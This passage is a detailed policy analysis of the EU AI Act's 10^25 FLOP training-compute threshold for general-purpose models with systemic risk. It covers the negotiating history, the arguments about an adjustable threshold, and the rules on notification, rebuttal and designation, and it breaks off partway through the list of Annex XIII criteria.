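# The EU AI Act's Adjustable Criteria for General-Purpose AI Models and the Limits of Training-Compute Thresholds

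## How the AI Act divides general-purpose models, and what a FLOP count is

The EU AI Act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), is a general law on artificial intelligence that binds anyone who sells or supplies AI in the European Union. Most of it concerns AI systems, meaning finished products such as a program that sorts job applications, and the rules for these depend on how the system is used. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, sets out four levels of risk, from banned practices down to uses with little or no risk. Chapter V covers general-purpose models, the large models on which companies build many such products. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline, the Act regulates these models by their capabilities, whereas it regulates systems by the risks they pose.

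Chapter V then separates out general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. All general-purpose models carry some duties, but these carry heavier ones. Capability is hard to measure, so lawmakers added training compute as a stand-in that is easier to count. The Act presumes that a model belongs in the systemic-risk group when its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The Commission can change that number as the technology changes.

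### What counts as a general-purpose AI model

A model is the trained core of an AI product. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and the structure that connects them. A system is the model plus whatever makes it usable, such as a chat window, filters and links to other software. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that runs one of OpenAI's GPT models.

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different downstream systems. The definition applies however the provider releases the model, but it excludes models still in research or prototyping that have not yet reached the market. Recital 99, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives large generative models as the typical example. A program that only plays chess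 or only reads X-rays would not qualify, however well it performed.

The provider is whoever develops such a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows that the definition covers providers from any country, whether they sell the model or release it for free. American and Chinese developers that offer models in the EU therefore have the same duties as European ones.

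Much of the commentary from 2023 uses the term "foundation model" instead. The Commission's original proposal of 2021 had no chapter on such models. In 2022 the Council, which represents the member states, proposed rules for "general purpose AI systems". In 2023 the Parliament proposed rules for "foundation models", a term that researchers at Stanford University had coined in 2021. The Parliament defined these models partly by their training on broad data at scale. The final text combined the Council's "general purpose" with the Parliament's "model".

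The recitals do not explain why the Parliament's term disappeared, but in recital 97 the lawmakers wrote that the definition should rest on a model's functional characteristics and distinguish models from systems for legal certainty. The replacement term, "general-purpose AI model", does both. There is some tension in the Act, since it defines the class by what a model can do but first sorts models within that class by how much computation went into training them.

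### Pre-training, post-training and inference

A new model's parameters start out as random numbers. In pre-training, the first and traditionally the largest stage, developers feed the model huge amounts of text, images or other data and have it predict a withheld piece, usually the next fragment of a text. A program measures the error and slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have reduced it. After trillions of fragments, the model has learned grammar, facts, programming languages and a good deal about how to reason, but it still tends to continue a text when the user wants an answer.

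Post-training turns this raw model into something people can use. Developers train it further on examples of good answers, on human judgments about which of two answers is better, or on problems in mathematics and programming where software can check the result. This last method can make the model more capable as well as easier to use.

Inference means running the finished model. The parameters no longer change, but each answer still requires computation, and a model that reasons at length before replying uses far more than one that replies immediately. The Act's threshold applies to training, so computation used to serve customers does not count towards it.

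### FLOP and FLOP/s

All three stages consist almost entirely of adding and multiplying floating-point numbers. A computer stores each of these numbers as a set of digits and an exponent, as in the scientific notation 6.02 × 10^23, so that very large and very small values fit in the same small space. Article 3(67) defines a floating-point operation, or FLOP, as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". Multiplying two floating-point numbers is one FLOP, and adding the product to a third is another.

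A FLOP count is the total number of floating-point operations in a computation, while FLOP/s is the number a machine performs per second. Readers easily confuse the two because many writers abbreviate them as "FLOPs" and "FLOPS" respectively. The Act's threshold is a total, so it does not limit how many computers a developer may own or how fast they may be.

To get a sense of 10^25, take a cluster of 16,384 chips, each with a top speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, which is roughly what one high-end AI chip of the early 2020s could do. Chips in a large cluster never sustain their top speed, because they spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Suppose they reach 40% of it, a figure that engineers call utilisation. Then:

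16,384 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 6.55 × 10^18 FLOP/s

10^25 ÷ (6.55 × 10^18) ≈ 1.53 million seconds, or about 18 days

With half the chips, the same training run would take about 35 days, and with a single chip it would take nearly 800 years, but the FLOP count would be 10^25 in every case. The measure appeals to regulators in large part because it doesn't depend on the size of the cluster or the length of the job, and because a developer can estimate it before training begins.

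### Two tiers of duties

The lower tier's obligations apply to every provider of a general-purpose model, and the upper tier adds more. There is one exception, for models that a provider releases under a free and open-source licence while making public the weights and the information on architecture and use.

| Duty | Most general-purpose models | Open-source models without systemic risk | Models with systemic risk |
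|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model evaluation, including adversarial testing | No | No | Yes |
| Assessment and mitigation of systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Tracking and reporting of serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
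| Cybersecurity protection | No | No | Yes |

The first four duties come from Article 53 (European Commission, *Article 53*, text current to 27 July 2026). The technical documentation must describe how the provider trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, and the provider must give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. The information for downstream companies has to give them a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do. The copyright policy must include a way to identify and respect rights holders' reservations of their works from text and data mining. The public summary follows a template from the AI Office.

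Annex XI of the Act requires the technical documentation to include a figure for training compute, and Article 53(5) lets the Commission set measurement methods so that these figures are comparable and verifiable. The count is therefore useful even for models far below the threshold. Open-source developers in the lower tier don't have to document it, but they still need to know roughly how close their model is to the threshold, because the exception no longer applies once a model has systemic risk.

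Article 55 contains the other four obligations, which Hogan Lovells' *The EU AI Act* (2024), a law firm's one-page chart, lists beside the first group. The provider must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it do something dangerous. It must assess and reduce the systemic risks the model could create at EU level. It must track serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office without undue delay. It must also protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on, since a thief who copies the weights would have the whole model without the provider's safeguards.

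A company can meet most of the lower tier's obligations with lawyers, record-keeping and a published form. For as long as the model is in circulation, the upper tier requires people who can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities and security that can withstand serious attackers. A model falls into the upper tier through the presumption at 10^25 FLOP or because the Commission designates it.

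Providers in both tiers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, a detailed set of commitments that the Commission has judged adequate. They may also choose their own means and have the Commission assess them. Formal European standards would offer firmer legal protection, because a provider that follows one is presumed to comply. But as of October 2026, the Commission had not yet asked the standards bodies to write any for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament.

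### Who enforces the chapter, and since when

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has exclusive power to enforce Chapter V, and does so through its AI Office. The AI Office has no separate legal existence, and the Act treats every reference to it as a reference to the Commission. The title of an Agence Europe report, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, indicates the office's size and the share of its staff assigned to AI safety. A scientific panel of independent experts advises the AI Office and can alert it to models that may pose systemic risk. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the panel's chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh.

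The duties in Chapter V have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers whose models were already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. According to EUbusiness, the Commission could not impose fines under the chapter for the first year, and the AI Office planned to work closely with providers during that time, especially those that had signed the code of practice. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists them: the Commission can demand information and documents, access a model to evaluate it, require a provider to correct a fault or reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

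Days before those powers began, the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It changed only one paragraph of the chapter on general-purpose models. The old Article 56(6) allowed the Commission to give a code of practice general validity across the EU by approving it in a formal legal act. The new version removes that option and has the Commission assess whether a code is adequate and publish the result. The lawmakers reasoned in recital 41 that codes have limited legal effect and do not need formal approval.

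The Regulation did not change Articles 51 to 55, which contain the threshold, the test for systemic risk and both tiers of duties, or the chapter's starting date. It rewrote Article 97, which governs the Commission's delegated powers, but kept the power to amend the threshold among them. CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026) likewise describes the main obligations for general-purpose models as "generally unchanged".

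Amendments outside Chapter V gave the AI Office sole charge, with some exceptions, of AI systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the provider of the underlying model. They also entitle the office to adequate resources. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

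The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. That date comes from Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. It fits with Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which on 26 August reported requests sent that week. (The story spread more widely on 1 September, when Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) and others carried it, so some accounts give the later date.)

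The Commission's questions differed by tier. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules, and the Commission picked out those that had not published the summary of their training data or had ignored its informal inquiries. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models also received questions about safety and security: how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety advice, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Mätzler confirms that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions under Article 55. A company that does not reply can expect a second request, and a fine if it ignores that too.

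## Why lawmakers made the criteria adjustable

In November 2023, three of the EU's largest governments still opposed binding rules for general-purpose models. Negotiators settled on a training-compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which the Commission would have the power to change, only in the last days before the political agreement on the AI Act on 8 December. A few months later, one of the lead negotiators said that FLOP counts might be irrelevant within a year.

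### How the negotiations reached two tiers

The Council and the Parliament entered the talks with positions that differed in scope as well as terminology. According to Kutterer's *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, the Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, days after ChatGPT launched, and limited its rules to high-risk uses. A provider could have avoided the rules by excluding those uses in its terms. The Parliament's rules, adopted in June 2023, applied to the models regardless of how they were used.

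Two people who worked on the Parliament's text differ on how much ChatGPT influenced it, according to their accounts in Lin (2024), *The Frontiers of Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. Peter Ide-Kostic, a Parliament official, said ChatGPT's impact was the main factor that showed the need to regulate highly capable models. Dragoș Tudorache, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, said his side had chosen a special regime for these models about a month before ChatGPT launched. They had first considered putting the models in the Act's high-risk category, but that category depends on what a system is for, and a language model has no single purpose. He said ChatGPT confirmed the choice and helped the Parliament work out the details.

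From July to December 2023, the three institutions negotiated a common text in closed meetings known as trilogues. By late October they were looking for a way to decide which models the rules should cover. Tudorache told Euronews that he saw no scenario in which the rules for foundation models would disappear, and that any definition would include ChatGPT. But Fleming-Jones reports in *EU AI Act trilogue to wrangle foundation models, governance issues* that Tudorache also said negotiators still had to find "technical criteria that accurately classify a foundation model" and were working hard on them.

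In the second week of November the talks nearly collapsed. Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk* reports that some members of a Council technical committee spoke against any regulation of foundation models at a meeting. The Parliament's representatives reportedly ended their session two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. Germany, France and Italy had changed their position under pressure from AI companies at home. France and Germany argued that the rules would hurt young European firms such as Mistral, a French developer. IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* quotes Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of the Parliament, as saying that when he left the room that day he would have given the plan "maybe 0% or 10% chance".

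On 18 November the three governments circulated a joint paper. Rinke, in *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation*, reported that they wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" and opposed "un-tested norms". They argued that the Act should regulate applications of AI because the risks arise there. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, they opposed including rules for foundation models in the Act itself. Another technical meeting on 27 November ended without progress on the issue.

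The Commission kept the two-tier plan under negotiation by proposing a compromise text that retained the tiers but weakened the rules overall. That text became the basis for further talks, according to *AI Act at risk* (2023), a note from that month by the law firm Taylor Wessing. Ide-Kostic gives much of the credit for the eventual agreement to Carme Artigas, who negotiated for the Council on behalf of Spain, which then held its presidency, and who brought France and Germany back into the negotiations.

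### Google's case for testing performance

In October 2023 Google, which expected to fall above a compute threshold, set out one of the most detailed objections to using one in *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*. It accepted that larger models tended to be more capable "as of now", but only if developers kept the same architecture, training algorithm and dataset. Improving any of these could produce better performance from fewer FLOP. Google pointed to small models such as LLaMA and Mistral 7B, which had done surprisingly well for their size, and to models trained to imitate larger ones. It concluded that even a regularly updated threshold could miss dangerous models.

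Google also gave the example of two models trained with the same number of FLOP, one of which is safer because its developer checks the data carefully and tests the model for safety before and after release, while the other developer does much less. This is a weak argument against the threshold, because the threshold is used to determine which developers must do the testing. If a powerful model were exempt because its developer had already tested it, nobody would check the tests. If anything, the careless developer in Google's example is the one who needs to be legally required to test.

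Google's paper was stronger on what should replace compute. It argued that regulators should test what a model can do, much as crash tests measure how a car behaves in an accident regardless of how it was made. Yet Google conceded that benchmarks and evaluations were "still very nascent" and that nobody had agreed on which to use. It also argued that any capability indicators fixed in the law would already have been outdated by the time of writing. It therefore wanted the Act to state an objective and leave the tests, thresholds and risk-reduction measures to voluntary codes.

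Google had an obvious interest in voluntary codes, and in the same paper it opposed mandatory external testing. But its technical points don't depend on that interest, and the December text partly overlaps with them. Under that text, the legal test is capability, which the Commission assesses with suitable tools and benchmarks, and compute only creates a presumption. The lawmakers differed from Google by making the duties binding and adopting a compute threshold to use until the tests were ready.

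### How the number changed in eight days

According to Kutterer, negotiators considered thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP, a hundred-thousandfold range. The idea of regulating capable models by compute came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. A prominent July 2023 paper had given 10^26 as an example of "one simple approach".

Two drafts from the last two weeks of negotiations show what was still undecided. Spain's presidency sent the first to the member states' ambassadors on 28 November, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The second, the European Commission's *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), leaked as the last trilogue began on 6 December.

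| | Draft of 28 November | Draft of 6 December |
|---|---|---|
| Compute that triggers the presumption | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than 10^25 FLOP |
| What counts | "Amount of compute" used for training | "Cumulative amount of compute" used for training |
| Separate trigger based on users | At least 10,000 registered business users in the EU | None |
| How the Commission changes the thresholds | Implementing acts | Delegated acts |
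| What else it can change by this route | Criteria for designation | Criteria for designation, benchmarks and indicators |

Both drafts justified the power to update by citing "evolving technological developments, such as algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". So the lawmakers had decided that the threshold should be adjustable before they agreed on its value.

The Parliament and the Council disagreed about who should control the changes. The Council presidency said in its note that it intended to insist on implementing acts, which give the member states more say. The Parliament wanted delegated acts, which it can block, and the presidency warned the governments that it would have to accept them for some of the six disputed provisions. By 6 December the Parliament had secured delegated acts for the threshold.

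Although the drafters deleted the user trigger, Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) relays a report that the number of business users would be among the criteria in a new annex, which the AI Office would use to designate models individually. The drafters were evidently in a hurry, since the designation clause in the leaked text still contained a cross-reference to the deleted trigger.

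The final round of talks lasted 37 hours, according to *Statement by Commissioner Breton* (Breton, 2023), issued on the night of the deal. The next day, Hacker (2023), a law professor who otherwise thought the duties in the upper tier "fairly comprehensive and good", objected that the 10^25 threshold was too high. To Hacker's knowledge, only GPT-4, potentially Google's Gemini and perhaps one or two other models exceeded it. The presidency's figure of 10^26 would have covered at most those few models.

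### What the lawmakers said about flexibility

Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act* reports that lawmakers used the broad term "general purpose AI" to keep the law future-proof. In recital 111 of the final Act, they similarly call the training-compute threshold an "initial threshold" and write that it should change over time to reflect technological and industrial developments.

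Tudorache explained the reasons most candidly in the interview that Lin published in summer 2024. He said the criteria for sorting models were "deliberately flexible" because FLOP counts "might be totally irrelevant in one year's time" if developers started using computing infrastructure differently. He expected the AI Office to watch the technology, consult scientists constantly and keep the regulation up to date.

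In the same interview, Tudorache traced part of this thinking to the industry. Large American companies first argued that they needed no regulation because the risks arose with the firms that built products on their models. When that failed, they asked for rules as flexible as possible, arguing that the technology was "still nascent" and constantly changing. Tudorache thought this "a very good argument" and said that lawmakers had used it. He was explaining why the Act lists duties and leaves the means of compliance to a code of practice, but the same reasoning applies to the threshold. A detailed rule fixed in the statute is likely to go wrong if nobody knows how the technology will develop.

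Lawmakers had already made the rules for high-risk systems adjustable. They fixed eight broad areas, such as employment and education, and let the Commission add or remove specific uses within them. According to a machine-made transcript in Digital Watch's *Session-Unpacking the EU AI Act* (2024), Gabriele Mazzini, who led the Commission's work on the Act, said at an April 2024 event that this would keep the Act future-proof. He was less comfortable with the chapter on general-purpose models, which he thought did not fit the Act's risk-based approach.

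The European Commission has since described the aim of an update more precisely in its published answers to common questions. The Commission may change the threshold's value or add further thresholds so that the threshold "continues to single out the most advanced models".

### The argument, and how well it holds

No negotiator set out the whole case in one place, but the drafts, the recitals and these statements add up to a fairly clear argument:

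1. The heaviest duties should fall on the most capable models.
2. In 2023 nobody could measure capability reliably enough to base a legal test on it.
3. Training compute was a usable stand-in.
4. The connection between compute and capability would shift.
5. Ordinary legislation would be too slow to follow it.

Lawmakers should therefore set a number now and let the Commission change both the number and the criteria around it.

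The three governments that circulated the joint paper rejected the idea that legal duties should depend on a model's capability. On this view, if the danger lies in how people use AI, the law should regulate uses, and a very capable model that drafts holiday itineraries needs no special attention. The argument has some merit. Google similarly noted that capability differs from risk, and that a weaker model can do more harm in a sensitive setting. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) gives the example of a model below the threshold that is built into critical infrastructure.

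The Act already has rules for high-risk uses, and the upper tier has a different purpose. Thousands of products may be built on a single model. If that model can help someone design a weapon, the firms building on it can't remove that ability or protect the original weights from theft. Kutterer argues that systemic risks are inherently not limited to one use, so regulating the model itself extends the Act's risk-based approach without abandoning it. Tudorache likewise said that the models' versatility and power had persuaded the Parliament to treat them separately.

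Kutterer also sees a gap in the approach. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to the most advanced capabilities, so a familiar problem such as bias might not count even if smaller models spread it across the whole market. Designation may help in some cases, because the Commission can consider the number of users. Moving the compute threshold would not help, because the definition would stay the same.

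The claim that nobody could yet measure capability well was sound in 2023. The best evidence for it is that Google, which opposed the threshold and wanted performance tests, admitted that the field had not settled on any. Kutterer describes one of the more ambitious attempts, the HELM project, which scored language models on seven measures, including accuracy, fairness and toxicity, but ran into problems with cost and access to data. Benchmarks also cannot be run until a model exists, at least in part, whereas compute can be estimated beforehand.

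But this claim was about the situation at the time. As evaluations improve, there is less reason to rely on training compute as a stand-in. The lawmakers evidently expected this, since they allowed the Commission to add benchmarks and indicators as well as change the compute threshold.

Compute appealed as that stand-in because training with more of it had generally produced more capable models, and because it is easy to use in law. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, summarise its supporters' practical arguments: regulators can measure compute objectively and early, and outsiders can verify it. These are good reasons to use compute as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look, but weaker reasons to choose any particular number. The Act's figure came from a range that had spanned five orders of magnitude and fell by a factor of ten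 in eight days, so it looks more like the result of bargaining than of measurement.

The Commission itself had limited confidence in compute as a measure. In 2025 it consulted the public on using compute for a different purpose, to determine whether a model is general-purpose at all. It asked whether compute was the best metric available "despite its various shortcomings", and said that a pragmatic metric was desirable to limit the burden on smaller organisations. FIZ Karlsruhe, a German research institute, answered "No" and objected to the possible use of FLOP as the sole criterion.

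The drafters named better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons the threshold would need to move. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with fewer FLOP, so dangerous models may fall below a fixed threshold, which is a reason to lower it. More efficient hardware doesn't change what a model learns from a given number of FLOP, but it makes them cheaper, so more developers can afford to exceed the threshold. That may be a reason to raise it, if the aim is to keep the upper tier small.

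The definition of high-impact capabilities adds a further difficulty because it refers to the most advanced models at the time. Even if algorithms stopped improving and the relationship between compute and capability stayed fixed, developers would still build larger models, and today's leading model would become ordinary. A fixed threshold would still identify models with a given level of ability, but it would no longer identify the most advanced ones. The lawmakers were therefore right that the number would become outdated, and later developments have confirmed this. However, they left unclear whether the Commission should track a level of danger or how a model ranks against its contemporaries.

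The claim that ordinary legislation is too slow has the weakest support. The institutions can amend the Act quickly when they face a deadline. The Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force only about eight months after the Commission proposed it in November 2025. The original Act took more than three years, which seems to support the claim. The Commission published its proposal in April 2021, ChatGPT appeared during the process, and the law entered into force in August 2024.

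A better reason to avoid full legislation is that it would reopen the rest of the Act to negotiation. In November 2023, an argument about foundation models nearly stopped the Act from passing, and a proposal to change the compute threshold could easily restart it. A delegated act confines the dispute to the threshold and the criteria. It is faster only if the Commission uses it, and so far the Commission has not changed the threshold.

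### Does flexibility undermine legal certainty?

Carey thinks lawmakers avoided the hard decision. In finance, where the term is older, "systemic risk" has a fairly definite meaning: the failure of one institution brings down others that depend on it. In the AI Act, it covers risks ranging from accidents to damage to democracy, many of them speculative. Carey argues that the concept stands in for what lawmakers did not know, and that making it a legal category made their uncertainty a lasting part of the law.

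Carey argues that the two ways of identifying systemic risk make the problem worse. The definition of high-impact capabilities is circular, since a model has them if it matches the best models. Lawmakers derived the compute threshold from models that already existed, and any revision will also be based on past models. Providers know the procedure for changing the rule but not what the new rule will be. Carey uses the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's phrase "empty formula-like obscurity" for rules that look decisive but postpone the actual decision. The companies that create the risk then make much of that decision themselves, because they help to write the code of practice that defines the risk.

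Carey retells the story of the EU's rules on fishing-net mesh to show what happens when law incorporates unsettled science. Regulators wanted small fish to escape, on the theory that this would protect stocks. Scientists later questioned catching the larger fish, since those were the most likely to produce large offspring. Carey uses the case against the AI Act, but it can equally support the power to amend the Act's criteria, because regulators who must act on science that may turn out to be wrong need to be able to change the rule afterwards.

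Carey's objections to the threshold are also in tension. He calls it unstable because the Commission can revise it, and rigid because it will misclassify models on either side. Both can be true, since a number can be inflexible today and different next year. But a more stable threshold would misclassify more models as the technology changed. Carey does not say that general-purpose models should go unregulated, and anyone who regulates them has to accept some of one fault to reduce the other.

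He is more convincing about the concept of systemic risk itself. The threshold identifies models that are subject to the duties, but not the dangers their providers should look for, and changing the figure from 10^25 would not fix that. Still, it is too strong to say that no decision has been made. A provider above the line has the upper tier's duties, and one below it normally does not. Companies can plan around the line even if they think it is in the wrong place.

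Meyers and colleagues raise a different objection in an issue paper for CERRE, a Brussels think tank. They argue that the compute thresholds abandon technological neutrality, the principle that a law should regulate what a technology does and not favour one way of building it. In their view, the Act's original rules for AI systems followed this principle, but the thresholds reduce a judgement about a model's qualities to a "one-dimensional technical metric". Amazon and Microsoft were among the members that supported the project, though the writers alone are responsible for the paper's content.

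They expect this to do practical harm because companies and officials will spend their effort on whether a model crosses the line instead of whether it is dangerous, and some companies will try to game the count. Any proxy also catches some harmless models and misses some harmful ones. Meyers and colleagues infer that lawmakers worried mainly about missing harmful models, because the Act makes it easier to add a model to the upper tier than to take one out. Yet a small model derived from a large one may inherit its dangers and still fall below the threshold.

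During the negotiations, Spain's presidency wrote in the note accompanying its draft that addressing general-purpose models "ensures that the approach is technology-neutral", a few lines before it introduced the compute threshold. That description fits the definition of a general-purpose model, which depends on the range of tasks a model can perform, and the underlying test of high-impact capabilities. The compute-based presumption is not neutral, however, because it covers a developer that gets its results from scale but leaves out one that reaches the same capability with less computation, unless the Commission intervenes.

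Meyers and colleagues suggest counting users as a more neutral alternative. Risk grows with the number of people exposed, and a user count doesn't depend on how the developer trained the model. Google had already criticized this idea in 2023. Users are hard to count when many companies build on the same model, the figure is known only after release, and a model with few users can do great damage if those users run critical services or mean harm. The timing seems to me the decisive problem for the most serious risks, because a duty to test a model for dangerous abilities is most useful before release.

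In their CERRE paper, Meyers and colleagues ask the AI Office to reconsider the role of the thresholds. Lawmakers included the power to amend for this kind of change. The paper accepts that the threshold was useful at the start, because it gave the office an initial list of models without a long debate over the vaguer criteria, but its authors expect it to matter less as the office gains experience. They note that a simple numerical test is useful in merger control, where regulators face a great many cases from across the economy. Only a handful of companies build models that might pose systemic risk, so the office should be able to examine those models more closely.

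An adjustable threshold makes it harder for a developer planning a training run to predict which duties will apply when the run finishes. But the certainty of a fixed threshold is useful only while it picks out the right models. If training methods improve, one company might use 2 × 10^24 FLOP to match a model that a rival trained a few years earlier with slightly more than 10^25. Under an unchanged threshold, the rival would have the full set of duties and the newcomer would have none, though their models can do the same things. Both companies could predict this outcome, but it would be hard to defend to the rival or the public.

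A fixed threshold would still leave providers uncertain. If it missed dangerous models, the Commission would have to designate them one at a time, and if it caught ordinary ones, their providers would have to argue for an exception. Each of those decisions would depend on the facts of a single model and be harder to foresee than a published change to the threshold that applies to everyone. The Commission could further limit the disruption from such changes by announcing them well ahead and explaining what evidence would lead it to make another.

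## How a model is classified, and who can change the test

Article 51 of the Act sets out the test for systemic risk, and Article 52 the procedure for applying it. The Commission can change the compute threshold and several other parts of the test by delegated act. It cannot use a delegated act to change the definition of high-impact capabilities, on which the whole test depends.

### Capability, compute and designation

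A model needs to meet only one of the two conditions in Article 51(1), according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, an online copy current to 27 July 2026. Point (a) covers models with high-impact capabilities, "evaluated on the basis of appropriate technical tools and methodologies". Point (b) covers models that the Commission designates because it finds their capabilities or impact equivalent to those in point (a).

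Under Article 51(2), a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, the criterion in point (a), but the provider can try to rebut the presumption. A model below that threshold may also have high-impact capabilities, but somebody has to show this without the presumption.

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities that has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of its harmful effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which means from the model to the many products that companies build on it.

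Lawmakers left it to the Commission to specify how to measure high-impact capabilities. In its non-binding interpretation of the Act, *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission wrote that it would do so through delegated acts. But LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that the Commission listed the systemic-risk criteria among its "de-prioritised" items in an internal note seen by the news service MLex. Without official tests, compute is the only part of point (a) that a provider can check with a calculation.

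### A standard that moves without an amendment

Under Article 3(64), high-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. The standard therefore rises whenever a developer releases a better model, even if the compute threshold stays at 10^25. The European Commission accepts this in its guidelines. It compares a model with competing models at the time of notification and does not take the definition to mean "a fixed level of capabilities".

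Suppose the best models of one year solve 60% of a hard set of programming problems, and a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP solves 58%. Two years later, the best models solve 95%, and a new model trained with the same compute solves 70%. The new model is more capable than the earlier one, but its provider has a far better argument that it is not among the most advanced models of its time. The presumption applies to both because both were trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

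As a fixed threshold becomes a less accurate test of whether a model meets the definition, more providers will have grounds for a rebuttal, but Article 52 allows one only "exceptionally". Lawmakers evidently expected the threshold and the definition to give the same result in nearly every case.

A relative standard also lets a dangerous model leave the upper tier without becoming any safer. If the best model in the world can help an amateur make a weapon, a new model with the same ability can still do so after ten others have overtaken that level. The European Commission gave a partial answer in a late-2024 version of its *General FAQ*, which said that the group of models with systemic risk may change as the state of the art advances and as society adapts to more capable models. Adaptation is plausible for risks such as convincing fake images, which people can learn to distrust, but much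 less plausible for biological weapons.

The definition is vague as well as relative. A strict reading of "match or exceed" would limit the tier to the one or two leading models. The Commission reads it as covering models that are "amongst" the most advanced, but neither the definition nor this reading specifies how far behind the leader a model can be. The definition also leaves unclear whether a model that leads in biology but trails in everything else belongs in the tier.

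### Notification

Article 52(1) gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission once its model meets the condition in point (a), or once the provider knows that it will. The notice must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition (European Commission, *Article 52*).

The lawmakers explain the early deadline in recital 112, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces alongside the provision in *Article 52*. Developers have to reserve computing capacity well in advance, so they can tell before training ends whether a model will exceed the threshold. Early notice gives the AI Office time to prepare for the release. The lawmakers were particularly concerned about open-source models, because safeguards may be hard to apply after a developer publishes the weights.

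According to the European Commission's guidelines, providers should estimate a model's total training compute before they begin the main pre-training run. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the two-week period for notifying the Commission begins. If it doesn't, the provider must keep tracking the total for as long as it develops the model, since later training may push it over the threshold. The notice has to give the figure to two significant digits, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explain how the provider estimated it.

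### Rebutting the presumption

A provider that wants to contest the classification has to send its arguments with the notification. Under Article 52(2), it must show that the model, "due to its specific characteristics", poses no systemic risk even though it meets the condition.

The European Commission's guidelines recognise two arguments a provider can make. It can argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, so the presumption is wrong in this case, or it can concede the capabilities and argue that they create no systemic risk. The Commission does not accept filters, refusals or other safeguards as grounds for the second argument, although they are the most obvious ones, because it considers that the model still poses the risks and that the safeguards are how the provider meets its duties. The guidelines give no example of a version of the second argument that would succeed, and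 it is hard to think of many.

The first argument is more promising, but the provider bears the burden of proof. It should submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training has not finished. The Commission also strongly advises it to describe anything else that affects capability, including the model's architecture, size, training data, training techniques and expected use of tools. The Commission then decides whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, so a provider whose model used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP is better placed than one whose model used 10^26.

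Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft of the decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. Article 52 sets no deadline for any of this, and the provider has the upper tier's duties while it waits. If the Commission accepts the arguments, those duties end when the Commission informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, and the Commission may then reverse its decision and restore the duties.

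### Designation and the Annex XIII criteria

The Commission can also place a model in the upper tier whatever its training compute. Article 52(4) lets the Commission act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert", a formal warning from the scientific panel. In recital 113, the lawmakers describe these alerts as an addition to the AI Office's own monitoring. An alert doesn't oblige the Commission to designate the model.

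For such a decision, the Commission must consider seven criteria, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* reproduces:

- the number of parameters in the model
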